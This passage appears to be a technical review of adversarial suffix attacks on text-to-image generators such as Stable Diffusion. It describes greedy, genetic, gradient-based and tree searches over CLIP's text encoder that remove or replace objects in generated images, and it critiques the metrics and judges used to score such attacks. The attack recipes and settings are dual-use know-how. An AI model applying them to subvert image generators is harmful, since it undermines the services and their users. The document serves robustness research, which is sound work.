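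The search never revisits an earlier choice, so it can miss the best string when one character's effect depends on another. Suppose "a" alone lowers the cosine to 0.90 and "b" alone lowers it to 0.92, but the best two-character suffix starting with "a" reaches 0.85 and the best one starting with "b" reaches 0.70. The greedy search picks "a" and can't get below 0.85 with two characters. CLIP's tokeniser adds to the problem because it can merge two neighbouring letters into one token. The search may choose the first letter for the effect of a token that disappears when the second letter is added.

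Beam search keeps several partial suffixes at each stage. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey of attacks on text models, defines greedy search as a beam search of width one and notes that wider beams find better solutions but take longer. In the example, a beam of width two would keep both "a" and "b" and find the suffix that scores 0.70. A beam of width ten would still need only about 2,800 encoder runs for five characters.

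### Combining good suffixes

A genetic algorithm starts with a set of complete suffixes, usually random, and improves the set over many rounds, called generations. In each generation, it scores the suffixes, favours those with the lowest cosines as parents, and makes new suffixes from them by crossover and mutation.

Crossover combines two parents. The survey describes one version that splits both parents at a point and joins a piece from each, and another that picks each word at random from either parent. If the first version is applied to characters, splitting `C63RR` and `E$9\'` after the second character gives `C69\'` and `E$3RR`. Mutation then replaces some characters at random, which can introduce characters that neither parent has.

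Zhuang and colleagues ran 50 generations of 20 candidates each, with a mutation rate of 0.3. If every generation scores 20 new suffixes, the search needs about 1,000 encoder runs, or fewer than one for every million possible lower-case strings. If the mutation rate applies to each character separately, mutation replaces an average of 1.5 of each child's five characters. This much change helps stop such a small population from filling up with copies of one suffix.

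Joining halves of two good suffixes produces a good suffix only if each half keeps much of its effect when separated from the rest of its suffix. Shahgir and colleagues suggest that CLIP meets this condition fairly well. They describe its text encoder as close to a "bag of words", meaning that word order and grammar have little influence on the output.

### Moving along the gradient

The greedy and genetic searches need only the encoder's output. An attacker who has downloaded the encoder can also compute a gradient, which gives the change in the cosine for a small change in the input. But text can't change by small amounts, because there is nothing halfway between "c" and "6". *TextGrad* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022) introduced a way around this for attacks on text classifiers, and Zhuang and colleagues based their gradient attack on it.

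The method gives every candidate at every place in the suffix a weight between 0 and 1. The weights at each place add up to 1, so they can serve as probabilities. At each step, the attacker draws several complete strings using these probabilities, runs the encoder on them and averages the resulting gradients. The attacker then updates the weights:

*u*′ = Π(*u* − η*g*).

*u* is the list of weights for one place, *g* is the averaged gradient and η is the step size. Subtracting η*g* from *u* usually gives weights that don't add up to 1. The projection Π replaces them with the nearest list of weights that are all between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.

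For example, if three candidates have weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the gradient is (2, −1, 0.5) and the step size is 0.1, the subtraction gives (0.3, 0.4, 0.15). These weights add up to 0.85, so the projection adds 0.05 to each, giving (0.35, 0.45, 0.20). The second candidate is now the most likely choice because its gradient was negative, which means that raising its weight should lower the cosine.

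Zhuang and colleagues used 100 steps with a step size of 0.1. Hou and colleagues found that 20 draws per step were enough for their classifiers. With 20 draws per step, 100 steps would take 2,000 encoder runs, each followed by a gradient calculation. The full method of Hou and colleagues also chooses which words of a sentence to change and penalises text that reads badly. A suffix of five meaningless characters needs neither, since its position is fixed and it doesn't have to read well.

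### Which of the three works best?

Zhuang and colleagues compared the searches on 20 prompts, with ten images per prompt, using the whole-prompt objective. A lower CLIP score means a stronger attack.

| Suffix | CLIP score | Fall from no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.277 | – |
| Random characters | 0.271 | 0.006 |
| Greedy search | 0.255 | 0.022 |
| Projected gradient descent | 0.226 | 0.051 |
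| Genetic algorithm | 0.203 | 0.074 |

A suffix of random characters, used as a control, barely lowered the score, so most of the genetic algorithm's effect comes from its choice of characters rather than from simply adding characters to the end of the prompt.

The ranking is weaker evidence about the algorithms themselves, because the sample was only twenty prompts and the searches did not all have the same budget. A greedy search with a wider beam, or a gradient search with more steps, might have narrowed the gap.

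However, a much larger test produced the same order. When Xia and colleagues reran these attacks on their short prompts, the greedy search lowered the CLIP score by 0.003, projected gradient descent by 0.016 and the genetic algorithm by 0.022. With 50,000 images for each condition, the order is unlikely to be due to chance. But the effects were far smaller than in 2023, and the genetic algorithm lowered the score by less than a third as much. The strength of a suffix attack evidently depends a great deal on the prompts or implementation details.

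Results from text classifiers agree with part of this ranking. On a standard set of film-review sentences, the gradient method of Hou and colleagues changed a BERT classifier's prediction in 93.5% of cases, compared with 87.8% for a greedy search over the same candidate words. Hou and colleagues did not test a genetic algorithm.

### Swapping tokens in the suffix

Shahgir and colleagues adapted greedy coordinate gradient search, a 2023 method for attacking chatbots. The search always keeps a suffix made of actual tokens and uses the gradient only to suggest replacements for them. One version changes a single token at a time, and the other can change several.

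Each iteration starts with the current suffix of five tokens. The attacker runs the encoder on the prompt and suffix, then uses the gradient to shortlist the five most promising tokens for each position. The difference between two tokens' gradient values estimates how much swapping one for the other would change the loss. With the earlier values of −0.1 for "m" and −0.9 for "porsche", replacing "m" with "porsche" should change the loss by about −0.8. The estimate can be badly wrong because it treats replacing a whole token as a small step.

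The attacker therefore tests 512 new prompts built from the shortlists. In the one-token version, the attacker makes each new prompt by choosing one position at random and replacing its token with a random one from that position's shortlist. In the several-token version, every position has a certain probability of receiving a new token. The attacker runs the encoder on all 512 prompts and starts the next iteration from the prompt with the best actual score.

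In the several-token version, the replacement probability starts at 100%, so the first iteration replaces the whole suffix. It then falls by one percentage point per iteration to 25%, where it stays for roughly the last quarter of the 100 iterations. The average number of replacements per iteration falls from five to 1.25, so the search can try very different suffixes early on and mostly refine what it has found later.

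The lower probability also helps preserve good suffixes. The algorithm moves to the best of the new prompts even if the old one scored higher, so it can easily lose a good suffix while it is replacing every token. At 25%, nearly a quarter of the new prompts are exact copies of the old one because none of their tokens were replaced, so the score almost never gets worse. The one-token version lacks this protection because it makes a replacement in every new prompt. In either version, storing the best suffix seen so far is safer than relying on the last one.

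Shahgir and colleagues compared the two versions on Stable Diffusion 2.1, using replacement attacks with the full vocabulary. They ran ten attacks on each of 100 prompt pairs. The several-token version succeeded in 26.4% of the 1,000 attacks and the one-token version in 24.4%. They conclude that changing several tokens at once makes the search converge faster.

A difference of 20 successes in 1,000 is weak support for that conclusion. If the attacks were independent, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about that size. The final success rates also don't show how quickly either search converged. Measuring that would require the search scores after each iteration.

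The settings may also have put the one-token version at a disadvantage. The paper uses *k* for both the length of the shortlist and the number of suffix tokens, and sets *k* to 5. If both numbers were 5, the one-token search had only 25 possible swaps at each iteration, and its 512 prompts would have contained each swap about 20 times. The several-token search had 3,125 possible suffixes at its first iteration, so its batch contained far fewer duplicates. A longer shortlist would make the comparison fairer.

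The search needs only modest computing power. Shahgir and colleagues ran all their experiments in about 500 hours on a single Nvidia RTX 4090, a graphics card for home computers. If they also ran ten attacks per pair on their larger set of 1,000 pairs, they made at least 12,000 attacks. Each then took at most about two and a half minutes, including the time to generate and judge the images.

### Changing the prompt first

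CAHS-Attack, which Xia and colleagues published in November 2025, uses one search for its three edits inside the prompt and another for its three-character suffix. Neither search uses gradients, which Xia and colleagues argue real attackers often can't access. But the attacker in their experiments runs the freely downloadable CLIP encoder, so gradients would have been available.

The first stage is a genetic algorithm without crossover, because combining two edited prompts could garble the text too much. A mutation either replaces an edited character with a different one, turning "bic)cle" into "bic#cle", or restores the original letter and edits another position, giving "bicyc!e". Both keep the number of edited characters at three. The edited prompts with the lowest cosines survive to the next generation, and the best of the final generation become the starting points for the second stage.

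The second stage is a Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from board-game programs. The root of the tree is an edited prompt. The first level of branches adds one suffix character, the second level adds another, and the third and last level adds a third.

On each pass, the search follows the branches with the lowest average cosine until it reaches the edge of the explored tree, where it adds another character. It fills any remaining places with random characters several times, scores each complete suffix, and updates the averages along the path. Xia and colleagues also save the single best suffix from the random completions, because an attacker needs only one, and the averages used in a standard tree search can hide an excellent suffix among many poor ones.

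Finding a three-character string hardly requires such an elaborate search, because only 69³, or 328,509, exist after lower-casing. At 10,000 prompts a second, trying them all on one edited prompt would take about 33 seconds and would certainly find the best one. The internal edits do need a shortcut, since a 20-character prompt has roughly 360 million possible sets of three edits. Xia and colleagues do not report the population size, number of generations, number of tree-search passes or running time, so nobody can compare how much computation CAHS-Attack and the older searches need.

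The full attack lowers the CLIP score far more than any suffix attack in the same tests. Xia and colleagues also ran the stages separately, and the results show which ones cause the drop.

| Attack | CLIP score, short prompts | CLIP score, long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.279 | 0.318 |
| Suffix search alone | 0.259 | 0.323 |
| Internal edits alone | 0.163 | 0.256 |
| Internal edits and a fixed suffix such as "###" | 0.160 | 0.257 |
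| Internal edits and suffix search | 0.149 | 0.253 |

The internal edits alone produce 89% of the full attack's drop in score on short prompts and 95% on long ones. The tree search for a suffix does no better on its own than the 2023 genetic algorithm, which lowered the score to 0.257 on short prompts. On long prompts, the tree search does not lower the score, and the greedy search, the most effective of the older suffix attacks, lowers it only to 0.313.

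The internal edits are effective at least partly because they can destroy the name of the object, as in "bic)cle". In "A photo of" plus an object, the name is almost the only content, so a search that minimises the whole-prompt cosine is likely to damage it. A long prompt also describes the setting and may hint at the object in other words, which would explain why the same number of edits does less damage. A useful control would be to delete the object's name from each prompt and generate the images again. If the CLIP score fell as far as it does under the attack, this would suggest that the edits do little more than remove the name.

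Xia and colleagues credit the second stage with more than their results support. They compared their searched suffix with a fixed one to test whether the benefit came from the choice of characters or just the extra length, and concluded it was the choice. On short prompts, adding the searched suffix to the internal edits raised FID, a measure of how far the generated images as a whole differ from real ones, from 65.6 to 118.9. But adding the fixed suffix instead raised it to 110.8, which is 85% of the same increase. On long prompts, the fixed suffix accounts for 90%. Choosing the characters does help, but most of this increase comes from adding any three characters.

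Xia and colleagues also tested swapping the two algorithms, using the tree search to edit the whole prompt and the genetic algorithm to choose the suffix. The CLIP score then fell only to 0.181 on short prompts and 0.285 on long ones. They present this as a test of the order of the stages, but it also changes what each algorithm is used for. The simplest explanation for the smaller drop is that the genetic algorithm is better at finding internal edits, which produce most of the effect.

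### Checking the picture during the search

*Verify Claimed Text-to-Image Models via Boundary-Aware Prompt Optimization* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses suffixes, but to find prompts that would expose a company secretly running a cheaper image generator than the one it sells access to. The first stage minimises the same whole-prompt cosine as the 2023 attack. It uses the one-token version of greedy coordinate gradient search, with a suffix of eight tokens, a batch of 256 and at most 100 iterations.

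Unlike a query-free attack, this search generates an image after each iteration. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, judges whether the image still represents the original prompt, and the search stops as soon as it doesn't. This gives up the main computational advantage of a query-free attack, but it avoids relying on a low cosine similarity as a sign that the image has changed.

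Another experiment by Zhao and colleagues helps to explain why the cosine is an unreliable sign. They moved the prompt embedding in small steps from "a photo of a corgi dog" to "a photo of a bagel" and generated ten images at each step. The images changed from corgis to bagels between about 50% and 65% of the way in Stable Diffusion 1.4, between 35% and 65% in Stable Diffusion 2.1, and between 45% and 70% in Stable Diffusion XL. If suffixes move the embedding in a similar way, a search could lower the cosine for many iterations with no visible effect, then change the subject of the picture with one more token.

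Zhao and colleagues look for prompts close to that point of change. They take the last suffix that left the subject intact and the first one that changed it, and repeatedly halve the distance between their embeddings to find where the picture changes. They then run a second token search for a suffix whose embedding lies close to that point. With the resulting prompt, the intended generator produces the original subject for some seeds and something else for others, while other generators behave more consistently. One prompt made Stable Diffusion XL produce a mixture of apples, shoes and buildings.

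The complete procedure took an average of 108 seconds per prompt for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 150 for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 323 for Stable Diffusion XL, again on one RTX 4090. Prompts with suffixes of five or six tokens identified the generator with an accuracy of about 0.72, compared with 0.96 for suffixes of eight or nine. Reaching a particular point in the embedding space is harder than moving away from the original prompt, so five tokens may still be enough for a suppression attack. Shahgir and colleagues found that the necessary length varies even between replacement attacks. Two tokens were enough to turn the red panda into a car, but turning a guitar in a music store into a piano took all five.

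An attacker could remove the young man the same way, by searching with the masked cosine and checking the image after each iteration, but the check would have to change. Zhao and colleagues ask the vision-language model whether the image faithfully represents the whole prompt. The answer would be no if either the man or the snake were missing, so a suppression attack needs a separate question about each.

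## How success is measured

When a search finishes, the attacker already has the cosine similarity between the clean and attacked prompt embeddings, which Xia and colleagues report as text similarity. A low value doesn't guarantee a changed picture, so researchers also measure the images, mostly with CLIP score and Fréchet Inception Distance (FID).

### CLIP score

CLIP's image and text encoders produce vectors of the same length, so a picture and a sentence can be compared directly:

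CLIP score(*y*, *t*) = cos(*I*(*y*), *T*(*t*)),

where *I*(*y*) is the vector for image *y* and *T*(*t*) is the summary vector for text *t*. Papers usually report the average over many images.

The score's meaning depends on the text the picture is compared with. For whole-prompt attacks, *A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion* uses the original prompt. A picture's score against "A snake and a young man" could fall because the man is missing, the snake is missing, or the picture is a mess. This ambiguity doesn't matter for a whole-prompt attack, but it makes the score nearly useless for measuring whether specific content was suppressed.

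Zhuang and colleagues therefore score suppression attacks by comparing each image with "This is a photo of" followed by the target. When the target is the man in a picture of a man and a snake, a low score is meant to show that the man is gone, but a ruined picture would also score low. They could have scored the same images against "This is a photo of a snake" too, and that score should stay about the same if the snake survives. Without it, only example images support the claim that the attack leaves the rest of the picture largely unchanged.

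The size of a drop is also hard to interpret. Clean pictures scored an average of 0.229 for the target, and the strongest attack lowered this to 0.186, with standard deviations of 0.03 to 0.04. An average over 200 images can reveal a drop of that size, but one picture's score is weak evidence of whether the target is in it.

To interpret the average, we need to know what pictures that never contained the target would score. Researchers could measure this by deleting the target phrase from each prompt, generating new images and scoring them against the same sentence. Suppose every clean picture shows the target and the average falls in proportion to the number of pictures that lose it. If pictures without the target score 0.18, a fall from 0.229 to 0.186 means the attack removed the target from 88% of pictures. If they score 0.10, the same fall means it removed the target from 33%. The paper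 doesn't include this control, so its scores are compatible with either figure.

Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026) leave a similar gap in *NegT2IBench*, which tests generators on prompts such as "a non-red cup". A generator that ignores "non-" may still draw a blue cup by chance. They point out that a control prompt without the colour would distinguish compliance from chance, but leave it for future work.

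### Attacking CLIP and grading with CLIP

Using CLIP for both the attack and the grading is partly circular. Text similarity is a fully circular measure, since the attack minimises the same number that the paper reports as a result. CLIP score is less circular if the grader compares the picture with the clean prompt, as Zhuang and colleagues do. The suffix then never enters the grader's text encoder, so the score can fall only if the picture changes.

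If the grader compares the image with the attacked prompt, the score can fall because the text is garbled. If an attack writes "bic)cle", for example, a good picture of a bicycle might match that text poorly. Xia and colleagues define their CLIP score as the alignment between "text prompts and generated images", but they don't specify whether they use the original or attacked prompts.

Even with the clean prompt, the grader may make the same mistakes as the encoder under attack. If CLIP has learned to associate young men with skateboards, for example, a picture of a skateboard might score well for "a young man" even if it shows no person. Using a different version of CLIP helps only a little, since all versions learn from captioned images in much the same way.

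It is also easy to accidentally grade images with the same CLIP version that the attacked model uses. In *GenEval*, Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023) compared several CLIP models with human judgments and found the best agreement with OpenCLIP ViT-H/14. Stable Diffusion 2.1 uses that model's text encoder, so OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 would be an awkward choice for grading attacks on 2.1.

### Fréchet Inception Distance

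FID compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. An image-recognition network called Inception turns every image into a list of features. The calculation then summarises each set by its mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which records how the features vary together:

FID = |μᵣ − μ₉|² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ₉ − 2(ΣᵣΣ₉)^½).

The subscript r marks the real images and g the generated ones, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. A lower FID means the two sets are more alike.

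FID doesn't take the prompt into account. If the real images were photographs of snakes without people, removing the man from every generated picture could lower FID, so a perfect suppression attack would look like an improvement in image quality. FID also describes only whole sets of images, so the single number that Xia and colleagues report for each set of 50,000 can't identify which images lack an object.

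Xia and colleagues' results on long prompts show that FID can be a misleading measure of attack strength. They treat a higher FID as a sign of more damage. Unattacked images had an FID of 17.95, while the four older attacks gave values between 15.8 and 16.6, so by that standard the attacks improved the images. The extra characters may have shifted the images slightly towards the style of the reference photographs.

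### Three labels and a majority vote

Shahgir and colleagues wanted a yes-or-no answer for each replacement attack, so they label each image by comparing it with two captions. For an attempt to turn a backpack into a cabin, the input caption is "A backpack in a forest" and the target caption is "A cabin in a forest". An image gets

- +1 if it matches the target caption,
- −1 if it matches the input caption,
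- 0 otherwise.

An image that shows both objects or neither scores 0, and only a score of +1 counts towards success. The researchers generate five images per suffix and call the suffix successful if at least three match the target. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks that succeed.

Under the majority rule, success depends partly on which random seeds are used. A suffix that produces the target in 30% of all possible images has about a 16% chance of producing it in at least three of five random images, and a suffix that produces it in 70% has about an 84% chance. An ASR over 1,000 attacks can average out much of this randomness, but five images are weak evidence about one suffix.

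Shahgir and colleagues also measure the base success rate (BSR), the fraction of attempts that produce a successful image when the prompt has no suffix. They generated 64 images for each sentence. The average BSR for target sentences was 0.82 in their hand-written set and 0.698 in the larger set made from photo captions. So even without an attack, many images don't match their prompts, or at least the automatic judge classifies them as mismatches.

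To choose that judge, the researchers asked three volunteers to label 200 random samples. Each volunteer saw an image with a checkbox for each caption and could tick one, both or neither. The majority answer became the reference label.

Raw agreement between raters can be misleading because some of it happens by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. The three pairs of volunteers had kappas of 0.659, 0.736 and 0.779. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and copes better when one label is much more common than the others, was 0.765 for the group. People mostly agreed, but a fair number of images were open to dispute.

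The researchers then tested four automatic judges against the volunteers' majority labels. Two were vision-language models, InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5, which gave a yes-or-no answer on whether the image matched a caption. The other two were versions of CLIP, which used similarity thresholds.

| Judge | Accuracy, three labels | Accuracy, success or failure |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 0.79 | 0.86 |
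| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| CLIP | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| CLIP-336 | 0.60 | 0.68 |

CLIP did poorly even though Shahgir and colleagues tuned its thresholds for the best result. If a quarter of the samples were successes, labeling every sample a failure would give an accuracy of 0.75, higher than either version of CLIP achieved. They used InstructBLIP for the rest of their experiments, although its labels still differed from the volunteers' on about one image in seven.

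### Why the labels do not fit suppression

A suppression attack has no replacement object, so the obvious target caption is the prompt with the unwanted phrase deleted. For the snake prompt, the input caption would be "A snake and a young man" and the target caption "A snake". Any picture that matches the input caption also matches the target caption, so a judge that answers both questions correctly never assigns the label −1, which is for images that match only the input caption.

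An untouched picture would match both captions and get 0. A picture of the man without the snake, or of nothing recognisable, would match neither and also get 0. A label of +1 would still mean a snake without a man, but a label of 0 would no longer show how an attack failed.

The judge's accuracy might not carry over to object removal either. Shahgir and colleagues measured it on captions that differed by one noun, such as "backpack" and "cabin". A judge that can tell those apart may still accept "A snake and a young man" as a caption for a picture that contains only the snake. The researchers reported that ASCII suffixes could consistently remove objects, but gave no success rate.

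### A score for suppression

A suppression score should count an image only if the target is absent and the other requested content is present. Here is an invented example with 100 images for each condition:

| Condition | Man absent | Man absent and snake present |
|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 10 | 8 |
| Attack A | 80 | 15 |
| Attack B | 60 | 55 |

The man is missing from 80 pictures with A and 60 with B, so A scores higher if only his absence counts. But A also destroys the snake in 65 of those 80 pictures, while B does so in only five of its 60. If success also requires an intact snake, B scores higher, with 55 successes to A's 15. A has seven more successes than the clean prompt, and B has 47 more.

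The clean images are necessary because the generator sometimes leaves out the man even without an attack. The clean and attacked images should also use the same seeds. Ten of the clean images have no man, so between 45 and 55 of B's successes could come from seeds that originally produced a man. Matching the seeds would give the exact number. It would also let researchers test only seeds whose clean image shows both the man and the snake, and report the BSR as the share of those seeds that pass.

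A third set of images should use random strings of the same length. If random suffixes produced 40 pictures of a snake without a man, most of B's success would come from adding any five characters, not from choosing them well. Several random strings are better than one, since a single string might be unusually strong or weak. Zhuang and colleagues included random strings, and the images in each column of their example figures share a seed, but they did not count how many pictures met both conditions.

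If the attacker chooses a suffix by checking generated images, the final test needs new seeds. Otherwise, the attacker may pick a suffix that happens to work on the seeds used in the search, and the score will be too high. Researchers should also decide in advance what counts as absence. If the prompt asks for a young man and the image shows an old man or a boy, the attack has removed the phrase's exact meaning but a person is still there, and judges may disagree about whether it succeeded.

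### Can a detector check the pictures?

A person or a program still has to judge whether each picture contains a man and a snake. An object detector is a natural choice because it looks for each object separately. GenEval uses a detector trained on MS-COCO, whose photographs are labeled with 80 kinds of object. On 1,200 images, Ghosh and colleagues found that GenEval's results matched human annotators' judgments 83% of the time, compared with 80% for CLIP score with a threshold tuned to each task. The annotators agreed with one another 88% of the time.

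MS-COCO's labels include "person" but not "snake", so this detector could check only half of the example. It is also less reliable on drawings and overlapping objects. For older generators, its overall scores are still close to human ones. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 23,000 annotations for eight generators and found that the original GenEval gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 a score of 44.8%, close to the 42.5% from people. But it gave Gemini 2.5 Flash Image only 75.4%, compared with 93.1% from people, because the detector had become less accurate as generators changed how they draw things.

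*DynEval* (2026) also describes cases in which GenEval misses clearly visible objects. *EPIC* (2026), which proposes a way to improve how generators follow complex prompts, reports that GPT-5.5 accepted 190 (83.7%) of 227 images that GenEval had failed. This check used another model instead of people. It also covered only rejected images, so it doesn't show how often GenEval wrongly accepts an image.

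In a suppression test, a detector that misses visible men makes the attack look more effective, whereas in an ordinary benchmark, missed objects make the generator look worse. If the detector misses 10% of visible men in clean pictures, it would report that 19 of the 100 clean pictures in the invented example have no man, when only ten do not. If an attack removes nobody but makes the pictures strange enough that the detector misses 40% of the men, the detector would report 46 pictures without a man. The attack would then seem to have removed 27 men when it removed none. The clean control can't correct this error because the attack changes the detector's miss rate.

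Lowering a detector's confidence threshold makes it less likely to miss an object. Elfatairy and colleagues count an object as present when the detector's confidence is as low as 0.03. For suppression, a low threshold is sensible for the man, but the snake needs a higher one, or a vague coil in the background could count as a snake. Open-vocabulary detectors, which search for objects named in text, avoid the limit of 80 labels. *Can Text-to-Image Models Draw from the Right Frame of Reference?* (2026) combines two of them, OWL-ViT and SAM 3.1, with a depth estimator and a vision-language model. The combination matched human judgments with 87.1% accuracy on a harder task that also involved the direction objects were facing.

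### Asking a vision-language model

A vision-language model can answer questions about a snake without a special label for it, but its accuracy depends heavily on the question. Elfatairy and colleagues compared eight of these models with human labels on 600 images. The best, Qwen3-VL-32B, agreed with the human labels at a kappa of 0.482 when asked whether the image matched the whole prompt. When it was asked a separate question about each object and statement, its kappa rose to 0.743. The team's own detector-based method reached 0.720.

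Wording a question negatively, as in "is the bench non-wooden?" instead of "is the bench wooden?", also lowered agreement for all eight judges, by between 0.013 and 0.188. A suppression test should therefore ask "Is there a young man?" rather than whether the man is absent. It should also ask "Is there a snake?", and count a success when the first answer is no and the second is yes.

These tests also show why accuracy alone is a poor guide. People accepted only 34.3% of the 600 images, so a judge that always rejected them would be right 65.7% of the time. An older model, mPLUG, was right 68.8% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.160. CLIP score also did poorly, as its ranking of the images had a correlation of just 0.131 with the human ranking, where 1 means identical rankings.

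NegT2IBench requires every named object to appear and tests whether its colour, material or position is wrong. It doesn't test whether a judge can confirm that a whole object is missing, so its results support the use of separate questions more directly than the choice of any particular judge for suppression.

Results from other benchmarks also favour breaking the task down. Kamath and colleagues found that combining answers about individual parts of a prompt gave a 94.5% chance of ranking a correct image above an incorrect one, compared with 92.4% for a single question about the whole prompt. The evaluation method in *GenOlympiad* (2026), a benchmark for recent image generators, matched human judgements on 348 of 365 questions (95.3%). But on 117 questions that required the judge to base its answer on specific evidence in the image, asking the model directly gave only 68.4% agreement.

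Even a good judge may give different answers when rerun. *KnowVis* (2026), which tests whether generated images reflect facts about the world, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview agreed with people on 94.5% of individual questions in one run and 91.7% in another with the same settings. When the model marked a requirement as met, people agreed 92.1% of the time in the first run but 83.6% in the second. A difference of two or three points between suppression attacks could therefore come from the judge. Researchers can check for this by rerunning the judge and having people label a sample of images from the clean, random-suffix and attacked sets, without telling them which set each image came from.

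## What short strings remove, and why they do not replace

The main measurements of suppression by short strings come from *A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion*. Zhuang and colleagues ran their three searches with the masked cosine on 20 prompts, with ten images per prompt, and scored each image only against the unwanted content.

| Suffix | CLIP score for the unwanted content | Standard deviation | Fall from no attack |
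|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.229 | 0.030 | – |
| Random characters | 0.223 | 0.037 | 0.006 |
| Greedy search | 0.204 | 0.037 | 0.025 |
| Projected gradient descent | 0.189 | 0.041 | 0.040 |
| Genetic algorithm | 0.186 | 0.040 | 0.043 |

The genetic algorithm lowered the score about seven times as much as random characters did, so the choice of characters matters. The genetic algorithm and gradient descent performed about equally well. The scores vary enough that each average over 200 images is uncertain by about 0.003, which is as large as the gap between the two methods.

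Zhuang and colleagues conclude that suppression is harder than a whole-prompt attack, for which the genetic algorithm lowered the score by 0.074. They may be right, but the results for the two attacks aren't directly comparable, because one score compares the images with a full prompt and the other with a single phrase. Greedy search even lowered the score more for suppression (0.025) than for the whole-prompt attack (0.022).

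### How precise is the removal?

Zhuang and colleagues claim that their attack can "precisely steer the diffusion model" to remove the target without changing the rest of the image much. Their evidence that the rest changes little is a figure with eight prompts. In one, the suffix removes a bicycle and leaves the brick wall behind it. In another, it removes a plate and leaves the apple. The other targets are a lake, a leaf, a flower, a basket, a field and a snowflake.

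Each attacked image shares its seed with a clean one, so the pictures show that a suffix can remove one thing and spare another. But the researchers chose the examples and never scored an image for what should remain, so the pictures don't show how often this happens, and "precisely" is too strong a word for the result.

The figure's caption also gives the aim as to "modify/remove" the target, which includes turning a bicycle into something else. For some targets, modifying and removing are nearly the same. A plate can disappear and leave a bare table, but if a lake disappears, the generator has to fill that part of the picture with other scenery, which a suppression attack does not specify.

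### A flower that would not become a leaf

Shahgir and colleagues tried to control which part of a prompt was removed. With five tokens of keyboard characters, their search could remove "a young man" from the snake prompt and "on a flower" from "a bee sitting on a flower", but it could not turn the second prompt into "a bee sitting on a leaf". They suspect that such tokens can disturb CLIP's embedding but can't add information to it.

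This is a conjecture supported by examples. Shahgir and colleagues did not count how many removals succeeded or how many replacements failed, and they did not measure the information in an embedding. Even when their method could use any token in the vocabulary, it succeeded in only 21.8% of replacement attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the model in the removal examples. The leaf might therefore not have appeared even without the restriction. Running the same pair of sentences with the full vocabulary would show whether it does.

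Longer strings did no better in a later test. In *Adversarial Attacks on Parts of Speech*, Shahariar, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to change an adjective, for example to turn a purple cup yellow, by appending 5, 20 or 50 keyboard characters. Stable Diffusion 1.5 kept producing the original image at all three lengths. Fifty characters allow far more combinations than five, so a shortage of combinations is probably not the main obstacle, although the search could have missed a string that works.

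This result differs from the 2023 finding that five characters can transform a picture, probably because the objectives differ. "A purple cup on a table" and "a yellow cup on a table" have very similar embeddings, so a suffix that moves away from one usually moves away from the other. A score that subtracts one similarity from the other therefore gives little reward for disrupting the whole prompt.

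There is also evidence against the conjecture. When Zhuang and colleagues appended `E$9\'` to "A black bicycle against a brick wall", Stable Diffusion drew robots. They wondered whether the "E" had combined with "wall" to suggest *WALL-E*, a film about a robot, and tested simpler ways to suggest the film.

| Change to the bicycle prompt | CLIP score with the prompt |
|---|---|
| None | 0.293 |
| Append "E" | 0.297 |
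| Append "WALLE" | 0.291 |
| Change "wall" to "wall-E" | 0.285 |
| Append `E$9\'` | 0.217 |

Only the searched string had a large effect, and writing "wall-E" outright only occasionally produced a robot. The film may still be part of the explanation, but five keyboard characters did add new content. The conjecture should therefore be narrowed to the claim that short strings can add content but can't reliably add the content an attacker has chosen.

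To remove the man, the search can settle on any embedding that produces an image without a man, and there must be an enormous number of those. Far fewer embeddings produce a bee on a leaf, so a crude disturbance is much more likely to remove the man than to put the bee on a leaf.

### Adding is not the same as removing

Suffixes that do replace an object usually contain words related to the new one. Zhang and colleagues show examples in which a single related token is enough, even though it doesn't name the new object. Adding "carnation" to a sentence about a lipstick produces a peony, "pepperoni" produces a pizza, and "spitfire" turns a green mamba in the jungle into a warplane.

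However, a relevant word doesn't necessarily remove the original content. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multi-modal Vulnerability of Diffusion Models*, measured separately how often the old object disappeared and how often the new one appeared. They attacked all 20 ordered pairs of five objects (car, dog, person, bird and knife), such as "a photo of car" with a bird as the target. For each pair, they generated 100 images and checked them with an object detector.

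They compared random tokens with three searches. Two were existing methods that they adapted to replacement, the 2023 genetic algorithm and MMA-Diffusion, which was designed to produce forbidden images. The third was their own MMP-Attack, which looks for four whole English words whose embedding is close to both the target's name and a picture of the target, excluding the 20 tokens most similar to the name. The table shows their results for Stable Diffusion 1.4 as the percentage of 2,000 images with each outcome.

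| Suffix | Old object gone, new one present | Old object gone, no new one | Both objects present | Old object only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 0.1 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 96.4 |
| Adapted genetic algorithm | 14.2 | 5.5 | 13.2 | 67.1 |
| Adapted MMA-Diffusion | 43.2 | 6.7 | 7.8 | 42.3 |
| MMP-Attack | 81.8 | 10.2 | 5.4 | 2.6 |

With the genetic algorithm, almost half of the images that contained the new object still contained the old one. For example, the attack might add a bird without removing the car. This is the reverse of the leaf example, where the old content disappeared but the new content did not appear. Replacement requires both removal and addition, and either can happen without the other.

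Yang and colleagues gave the genetic algorithm a different goal from that of the original suppression attack, so its row does not measure that attack's success rate. The 81.8% also does not show that replacement is easy in general, because "A photo of car" describes no setting that the attack must preserve, and the detector checks only for two objects.

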